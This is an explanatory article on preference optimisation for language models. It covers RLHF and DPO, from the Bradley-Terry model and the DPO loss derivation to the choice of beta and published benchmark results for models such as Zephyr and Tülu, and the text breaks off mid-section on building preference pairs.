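# Training Language Models on Chosen and Rejected Responses: Effects on Style, Helpfulness and Reasoning, and What Is Not Guaranteed

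## Preference pairs and the first methods built on them (2017 to 2022)

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Developers apply it late in training, when the model already writes fluent text, mostly to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023. It simplified reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed between 2017 and 2022, while keeping RLHF's data, statistical model of preference and training objective.

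### Tokens, probabilities and imitation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one depending on the prompt and the tokens before it. A product of several hundred numbers below one is inconveniently tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

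log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, y₁ is its first token, and π is the model, which researchers call the "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.09 and log-probability −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. No term in the sum can be positive, so a long response usually has a much lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

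Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but often does nothing more. The textbook chapter *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces an early failure in which a GPT model, instructed to translate "The small dog" into French, instead continued the sentence in English by saying that the dog crossed the road.

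The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and continue next-token training on them, using the loss −log π(y | x), which falls as the example response becomes more probable. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes several limits of this kind of imitation. An invented fact and a slightly odd synonym can raise the loss by the same amount, though readers care far more about the invented fact. Training also makes every example more probable, including the bad ones. Finally, the model learns to predict each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

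### What a preference pair holds, and who labels it

SFT data contain no examples of what to avoid. A preference pair supplies one, next to something better.

Suppose the prompt is "A coat costs $40 after a 20% discount. What was the full price?" One response reads, "Happy to help! To undo a 20% discount, just add the 20% back. 20% of $40 is $8, so the full price was $48." The other reads, "$50." The first response is friendly and shows its working, but it is wrong, because 20% off $48 is $38.40. A labeller in a hurry could easily pick it, and the wrong answer would then enter the training data as the chosen response. The label records only which response was chosen, not whether the labeller liked the worked steps or believed the answer was $48.

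Even a careful label means only that the chosen response was judged better than the alternatives shown. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, and that sometimes every response shown is wrong.

In the early work people did the labelling. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses at a time, because a single ranking yields many pairs: six from four responses, 36 from nine. Votes on websites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange are a cheaper source, since two replies to the same post with different vote counts already form a pair. A language model can also act as the judge. The makers of UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that Jurafsky and Martin describe, collected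 responses from a range of models and had GPT-4 rank them. And for some prompts a program can check the response, for instance against the known answer to a sum, or against an instruction to begin every sentence with the letter g. The response that passes becomes the chosen one. (A check of this kind would have caught the $48 coat.)

Companies have not disclosed how they mix human and AI labels for their current commercial models. Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 and reports that many teams new to the work skip human data and use AI labels or ready-made reward models.

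Comparisons are useful because judging a response takes less skill than writing one. Many people who could not write a good summary can tell which of two is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) designed their method for tasks where a person can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. They also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores.

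Although comparisons are easier to make, they are not necessarily reliable. In the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, labellers who had passed a screening test agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so a second person would have reversed roughly one label in four. Stiennon and colleagues measured the same rate of agreement among their own researchers. Some of the disagreements were presumably over near-ties, where the label hardly matters. Others will reflect haste, or habits such as favouring responses that agree with the labeller.

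### From choices to scores

A list of wins and losses is awkward to optimise against, so the early methods turned it into scores. They assumed that every response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

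The function on the right is the logistic sigmoid, usually written σ. If response A scores 1 point more than response B, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a 2-point lead gives 88% and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting how often the stronger one wins.

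The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a single score has no meaning on its own. The model also places all preferences on a single scale, which rules out someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. When the gap between two scores is large, it predicts that raters almost never make errors. Christiano and colleagues thought human raters make some mistakes however obvious the comparison, so they added a 10% chance that a rater answers at random.

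### The first pipeline

RLHF for language models usually starts from an SFT model. Developers sample several responses to each prompt, often from that same model, and labellers compare them.

The next step is to fit a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers normally build it from a copy of a language model by removing the final layer, which produces token probabilities, and putting in a layer that produces one number. They then train it on the pairs with the loss

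−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

which is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the labeller's actual choice. When the reward model puts the chosen response 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. When it puts the chosen response 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Absolute quality appears nowhere in this formula. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such scores carry over to new people by training reward models on some labellers' choices and predicting those of others. The predictions were right 69.6% of the time, which is not far below the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves.

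The reward model then replaces the labellers in training the policy, which starts as the SFT model. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. The algorithm was typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small. This loop needs prompts but no further labels, so it can use far more responses than labellers could judge.

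Left alone, the loop goes wrong. The reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores become unreliable on text unlike anything in that set, which is where a policy in search of high scores tends to end up. The early methods therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it here, one samples responses from the policy, takes for each the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The whole objective fits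 on one line:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, π_ref is the reference model, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. If the policy makes a response four times as probable as the reference model does, that response incurs a penalty of β × log 4, or about 0.14 points of reward when β is 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a small one lets it move further from it to increase reward. DPO later optimized this same objective with a loss computed directly on the pairs.

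Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained a series of policies against one reward model at different values of β and asked people to judge the summaries. People preferred the summaries after light optimisation. With more optimisation, their ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores went with worse summaries. The penalty limits this over-optimisation but does not correct the reward model's scores, and the formula does not show in advance how much optimisation is too much.

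### Three experiments

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained against it. From 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, which there was no obvious way to specify with a hand-written formula. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

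In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a language task, summarising Reddit posts. They measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the one written by the post's author. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) won 61% of these comparisons, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. This was strong evidence that a preference stage could matter more than size, but weaker evidence that comparisons are better training data than demonstrations. The imitating model learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, while the comparisons took thousands of hours of supervised labelling. The researchers said they could not afford to collect demonstrations of comparable quality. The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over imitation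 at 6.7 billion parameters.

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues applied the full pipeline to general instructions, using prompts from OpenAI's customers and from the labellers, to produce InstructGPT. Labellers preferred its responses to those of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. Part of that gain came from SFT, but InstructGPT also had a win rate (the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its response) of 73% against a model trained with SFT alone, so training on preferences added a good deal beyond imitation. Labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Reinforcement learning lowered scores on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, but mixing pretraining text back into the training recovered most of the loss. InstructGPT still made up facts and hedged at length over simple questions.

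Using the pairs through reinforcement learning took a lot of computation. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser this way took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). PPO also uses four models during training: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward an unfinished response will receive. Jurafsky and Martin note that DPO needs only two models.

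## Training directly on pairs (2023)

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University replaced RLHF's separate reward model and reinforcement learning loop with one loss that applies to the language model itself (the policy). The method works because the RLHF objective has an exact solution that expresses the reward in terms of the policy. This turns the loss for training a reward model into a loss for training the policy.

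### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit inside one average. Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives a minimisation problem with the same best policy:

minimise E[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the log of e^(r/β), the second term can move into the denominator of the first:

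minimise E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)))]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator, and it would be smallest if the two matched. But the values of this denominator, added up over all possible responses, do not come to 1, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), makes it one. The division leaves an extra term, −log Z(x), which the policy cannot affect. The best policy is therefore

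π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores 0, 1 and 2, and that β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^(score) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to Z = 2.79. Dividing by Z gives the best policy's probabilities, which are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The highest-scoring response has gone from least to most probable, but the other two remain possible.

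Researchers knew this formula before 2023 but could do little with it, because Z adds up a term for every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. The step also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a real network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so it may be unable to represent the exact solution, which weakens the method's guarantees.

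The next step is to solve for the reward. Taking logs of both sides and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This requires only that the reference model give every response a nonzero probability. In the three-response example, the logs of the ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z (1.03) to each recovers the scores 0, 1 and 2.

Z is still there, and still impossible to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and two responses to the same prompt share the same Z(x), so it cancels:

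r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x))

The cancellation depends on both responses answering the same prompt. It does not make the method less general. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, for any reward function, exactly one function of the form β log(π / π_ref) predicts the same preferences and has the same best policy.

Putting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a labeller picks A over B, without a reward model. This assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the labellers. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that this is a strong assumption. If labellers pick A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, then under the model they must pick A over C 88% of the time, because the score differences add up. Labellers who pick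 A over C only 75% of the time still rank the three responses consistently, but no set of scores reproduces their choices, so a larger network doesn't help.

Finally, since nobody knows π*, the policy being trained takes its place, and training adjusts that policy to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)))

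This is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π / π_ref), which is called the implicit reward of a response. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, so the loss is −log σ(margin).

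### One pair, before and after

In a hypothetical pair, the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 under the reference model and the rejected response has −38, with β set to 0.1. Training raises the chosen response's log-probability to −38 and lowers the rejected response's to −46.

| Response | Reference log-probability | Log-probability after training | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
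| Chosen | −40 | −38 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −46 | 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. After training, the margin is 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1.0 and the loss is 0.313. The probability of the labeller's choice, computed from the implicit rewards, has risen from 50% to 73%.

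The changes in probability are much larger than they appear from these figures. The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one is about 3,000 times less probable.

The loss measures how far the policy has improved on the reference model's odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, so it can fall while the policy still favours the rejected response. If training had stopped with log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen response and −39 for the rejected one, the rejected response would still be more probable, but the margin would be 0.1 and the loss would already have dropped to 0.644. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without the reference term, the loss could reward the policy for responses that were likely before training began. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can also reach the same 0.313 when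 the chosen response has become less probable.

### What each update does

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a quantity rises fastest as the parameters change, and each step goes against the gradient of the loss:

∇loss = −β · σ(−margin) · (∇log π(chosen | x) − ∇log π(rejected | x))

One gradient term in the brackets raises the log-probability of the chosen response, and the other lowers that of the rejected response. The reference model is frozen, so it contributes no gradient.

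The factor σ(−margin) sets the strength of both. It equals the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. When the rejected response's reward is higher by 3, the factor is 0.95. It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at the end of the worked example, and 0.05 once the chosen response leads by 3. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly and very little to pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

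"Wrongly" here means contrary to the label. Suppose a hurried labeller has picked the friendly answer that gives the coat's full price as $48, but the policy's implicit reward is still higher for the correct answer, "$50." The pair then gets a large weight, and the update lowers the probability of the correct answer. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes more generally that the second term lowers the probability of the rejected response whether that response is right or wrong.

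Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one without DPO's weighting. On Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote summaries that were mostly the word "when" repeated dozens of times. The researchers attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so unweighted training can keep pushing it down, whereas DPO's push weakens as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows.

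### Why not just imitate the chosen responses?

Running SFT on only the chosen responses in a set of pairs can make the rejected responses more probable too.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more probable than the chosen ones. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained a model 200 times larger, Llama-2-70B-chat, on correct solutions to school maths problems. This also raised the log-probability of incorrect solutions, which remained only slightly lower than that of correct ones.

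The SFT loss has no term for the rejected response, so it does not penalize the model for making that response more probable. Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and many phrases, so an update that makes one more probable tends to make the other more probable too. Some of this is useful, since a model new to dialogue has to learn what dialogue looks like, but it does little to make good answers more probable than bad ones.

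DPO works on the difference. If two solutions to a maths problem begin with the same three lines, the tokens in those lines have identical log-probabilities in both, and their contributions to the margin cancel exactly. All of the training signal comes from the point where the solutions part. (It still can't tell which later token was the mistake. The label covers the whole response.)

### Choosing beta

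The best policy depends heavily on β. For the same scores in the three-response example, the formula gives the top response a probability of 0.53 when β is 1 and more than 0.9999 when β is 0.1.

There is also a limit on how far the best policy can move from the reference model. It must score at least as high on the objective as the reference model, which has no penalty, so its gain in reward must be at least β times its KL divergence. *Style-Debiased DPO* states the equivalent bound that the divergence is at most the gain in reward divided by β. For a gain of 1 point, the divergence can be at most 10 when β is 0.1 and at most 2 when β is 0.5.

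The loss calculates the margin by multiplying the relative change in log-probability between the two responses by β. A margin of 1 therefore requires a relative change of 10 when β is 0.1, but only 2 when β is 0.5. With a larger β, the model can fit the labels with a smaller change.

The 2023 experiments used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Meta used 0.1 for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and Thinking Machines' practical guide, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, still recommends starting at 0.1. Values of β are not comparable across variants of the loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, gives a β of 5, but its version of DPO divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens in the response. For a response of 50 tokens, this is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a β of 0.1.

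All this describes the exact optimum, and real training runs stop well short of it. β also multiplies the gradient, so a small β makes the updates smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, found that when the learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) stays fixed, the distance from the reference model is close to zero for very small β, peaks at an intermediate value and then falls, rather than shrinking steadily as β grows. Runs with nearly identical loss curves can also differ several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference model, so the loss doesn't show how far a model has moved.

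Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best combination scored 295 Elo points above the worst, so it would win about 84.5% of comparisons between them. The worst combinations made the model worse than the SFT model it started from. The loss on held-out pairs did not identify the good combinations. On a scale from 0 for the best combination to 1 for the worst, the one with the lowest held-out loss scored 0.53 on average. Good settings for one preference dataset did not carry over reliably to another.

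### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and an early version of GPT-4 as the main judge. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they led many people to try the method.

The first task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, took 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens, and sampled four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, which gave six pairs per opening. Because the classifier's score was the true reward by construction, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's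 scores directly. That version had better information than DPO, so its lower reward must come from the optimisation. This supports the view that DPO is easier to run well, though a better PPO implementation might have closed the gap.

For summarisation, they started from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, and trained it on the Reddit comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always takes the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, where the choice of token is more random, PPO's performance could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. SFT on the chosen summaries alone brought no significant improvement.

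The researchers also asked people to compare the two methods' summaries directly, and they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when also asked to consider concision. This seven-point change from rewording the prompt is larger than DPO's four-point lead over PPO. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because they had noticed that GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

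The Reddit-trained DPO and PPO models then summarised news articles. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO still did better than PPO on this unfamiliar text, but both models usually lost to the reference.

The third task was dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in a chosen and a rejected reply. No suitable SFT model existed, so the researchers first trained Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies and then applied DPO. DPO was the only computationally practical method whose replies GPT-4 preferred to the chosen replies in the test data. It roughly matched a procedure that requires far more computation, which samples 128 replies and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The experiment has no proper comparison with PPO. The one PPO-trained model the researchers tried did no better than the base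 Pythia model, and they used the 128-sample procedure as a stand-in for PPO.

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO performed as well as PPO-based RLHF or better "with virtually no tuning". The evidence supports this for the tasks and implementations they tested. It has not held up well as a general description of DPO, because Mahadik and colleagues found that much depends on the settings.

### Why the method spread

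When DPO arrived, many groups outside the largest companies were trying and failing to reproduce RLHF. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* that most openly available "aligned" models had been through only SFT. Adoption still took several months because people had to find suitable data and, as Lambert adds in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, surprisingly low learning rates. Zephyr-β showed in October 2023 that DPO worked for a general chat model, and Tülu 2, Llama 3 and Nemotron 4 followed.

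DPO was attractive mainly because it needs so little. For each pair, an update uses four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under both the policy and the reference model. Standard software for training language models already computes log-probabilities. Developers don't have to train a reward model, and they skip the slow part of PPO, which is generating responses from the policy during training. Since the reference model never changes, they can also compute its log-probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use.

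DPO took much less computing time than PPO in published comparisons. In *Tulu 3* (2024), PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time, and PPO's average scores were similar or slightly lower. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), training a model with 13 billion parameters took three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, compared with 9 hours with DPO. Meta's Llama 3 team also tried PPO but chose DPO because it needed less computation for large models and did better on tests of instruction following.

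DPO learns only from the responses in its dataset, so if those look nothing like what the model would write, it trains the model on text it rarely produces. Thinking Machines therefore advises developers to begin with a little SFT or to collect pairs from the model they are training. Removing the reward model also removes a restraint on training, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that a model trained with DPO can drift towards giving a single answer with near certainty.

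DPO is still in use, usually as one stage among several. Lambert lists Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO or a variant. Lambert judges that DPO produces solid models but not the best ones, since most large laboratories have the resources for methods that could produce better ones. In November 2026, *Limite 1B* described a pipeline that combined SFT and reinforcement learning with a single pass of DPO over about 18,000 pairs.

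## Helpfulness and how the gains were measured (2023 onward)

Once DPO had made preference training cheap enough for many teams to try on a chat model, they needed to measure how much more helpful the model had become. The training loss and margin describe the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs, not the responses the model writes afterward, so a person or another model has to read those. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, describes an extreme case. In one attempt to use DPO to teach the model to refuse harmful requests, the model learned to rank almost every training pair correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

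### Votes, judges and win rates

The most direct way to measure helpfulness is to ask people. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. These votes reflect tone, clarity and whether the answer dealt with the request, but they reflect a factual error only if the voter already knows the fact or looks it up.

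Votes take time to collect, so developers of open models came to rely on language models as judges (LLM judges). *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) used two benchmarks of this kind. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates a model's answers to an opening question and a follow-up on a scale from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model, and the score is the model's win rate.

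A model's win rate depends on the baseline it is compared with. AlpacaEval's first baseline was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which GPT-4 Turbo beat 97% of the time, and AlpacaEval 2 made GPT-4 Turbo the new baseline. An 85% win rate from 2023 is therefore not directly comparable to a 35% win rate from 2024. Win rates also ignore how much better or worse each answer is. A model that words 90 out of 100 answers slightly better than the baseline does and gets the other 10 dangerously wrong scores 90%. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate of 86% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

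Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 is biased as a judge towards models trained on its outputs and towards long answers that may be wrong. AlpacaEval gives GPT-4 no answer key, so a response can win despite containing a mistake that GPT-4 misses.

In 2024 AlpacaEval added a correction for length. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the prompt, then recomputes the win rate as if the lengths were equal. For example, a model that wins 60% of comparisons leads by 0.41 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the regression attributes 0.30 of those points to longer answers, the length-controlled win rate is σ(0.11), or about 53%. The correction does not adjust for the judge's other preferences or for errors.

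### Zephyr and Tülu 2

The Zephyr team started from the base model Mistral 7B. They ran SFT on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo, then DPO on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they used the response with the highest average score as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

SFT alone gave 6.64 on MT-Bench and a win rate of 85.7% on AlpacaEval. One pass of DPO raised these to 7.00 and 86.1%. The 0.4-point gain on AlpacaEval is well within the noise, though Tunstall and colleagues call the increase large on both benchmarks. The final model, after three passes of DPO, scored 7.34 and 90.6%. A second round of SFT on the top-scored UltraFeedback responses, in place of DPO, lowered the scores to 6.19 and 78.5%, so the comparisons contributed something that imitation did not. DPO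 without any SFT scored only 4.76 and 30.8%, and that model followed its answers with strings of the markers that separate speakers in a chat.

GPT-4 both labelled Zephyr's training pairs and graded its answers, so part of the gain may be a better fit to GPT-4's tastes. One of the team's own hand-picked examples shows how easily a judge could miss an error. A startup invests $8,000 in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model put the total at $16,000, and the DPO model correctly put it at $12,000. For a third year at half the previous amount, the DPO model correctly gave $2,000, then added that the three-year total would be $12,000. (It would be $14,000.)

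*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Zephyr's DPO recipe to Tülu 2, a set of models built on Llama 2. AlpacaEval win rates rose from 73.9% to 85.1% at 7 billion parameters, from 78.9% to 89.5% at 13 billion and from 86.6% to 95.1% at 70 billion. The largest model gained most in Bradley-Terry points, where the gains were 0.70, 0.82 and 1.10 in order of size. It gained least in percentage points because the same improvement adds fewer of them as a win rate nears 100%.

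Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, changed by half a point or less at every model size. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, the two larger models lost 13.5 and 17.8 points, probably because the training data were mostly in English. Results on the judged benchmarks sometimes moved in opposite directions. At 7 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 11 points while the MT-Bench score fell from 6.30 to 6.27. Answers also grew longer at all three sizes.

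Ivison and colleagues left out TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, because they found its prompts in UltraFeedback. Zephyr was also trained on UltraFeedback, so its published TruthfulQA score has the same problem.

### Tülu 3 and the reports of 2026

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published scores after each stage of training, which makes the contribution of DPO easier to isolate. They used a much larger and more varied set of pairs, many of them comparing their own SFT model's responses with those of other models, and they removed test questions from their copy of UltraFeedback. Each cell gives the score after SFT and then after DPO:

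| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 → 56.1 | 55.7 → 67.9 | not reported |
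| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

The win rate rose by about 20 points at every model size, even after controlling for length. Scores on the knowledge tests changed much less, and PopQA, the most direct test of recall, did not improve. TruthfulQA did improve, by 9 and 12 points. The version used here measures how the model divides probability between prewritten true and false answers, so the score can rise without the model learning new facts. DPO may have changed which familiar answers the model favours. Safety scores fell at all three sizes, which a chat win rate would not have shown.

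*Apertus 1.5* (2026), an October report on a family of open models, describes a similar jump in chat scores. Its developers run DPO after reinforcement learning. The DPO stage raised AlpacaEval scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, by 12.1 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 33.5 for the 70-billion-parameter model. It also added about 13 points on tests of tool use, so the benefit extended beyond chat. The larger model's average chat answer nearly doubled in length, from 253 tokens to 495.

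Preference training sometimes raises knowledge scores. In *EngGPT2* (2026), SFT barely changed the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but a preference stage using a method related to DPO raised it from 50.7 to 57.3. Better reasoning may explain much of this gain, since many MMLU-Pro questions take several steps to solve and the same stage greatly improved competition mathematics scores. The gain was only 2.3 points on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

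Long answers need to be checked claim by claim, because a single answer can contain both correct and incorrect facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) does this for successive versions of OLMo 3 7B. The DPO version made more claims that the evidence supported than the SFT version did, and it also refused more often. Whether the DPO version was more helpful depends on whether it would have answered the refused questions incorrectly.

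### How much is the data and how much the algorithm

Tülu 3's preference dataset differed from Tülu 2's in size, source and variety, and its base models were newer, so comparing the two generations doesn't show what produced the gains. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by much of the Tülu 2 team, separately varied the preference data, the training algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during PPO. Better preference data helped most, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data gained up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Larger reward models helped with mathematics but made little difference elsewhere.

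The best data in that comparison were synthetic, covered many kinds of prompt, and had separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. With separate scores, the judge has to consider a false statement in a pleasant answer, but that answer can still win if the scores are averaged.

### Building pairs for writing, instructions and safety

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Chinese video company Bilibili built over 100,000 pairs for a chat model with 1.9 billion parameters. The report appeared in July 2026 but compares its model with ones from 2024 or earlier, so its account of the data is more useful than its scores.

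The team used a different method for each of three goals. For writing, they sampled responses to prompts from their SFT data, scored them with their own reward model and paired them by score. A story or speech has no single best version to imitate, but a reward model can rank several attempts. For instruction following, people constructed and labelled the pairs. One success was keeping to a requested length.

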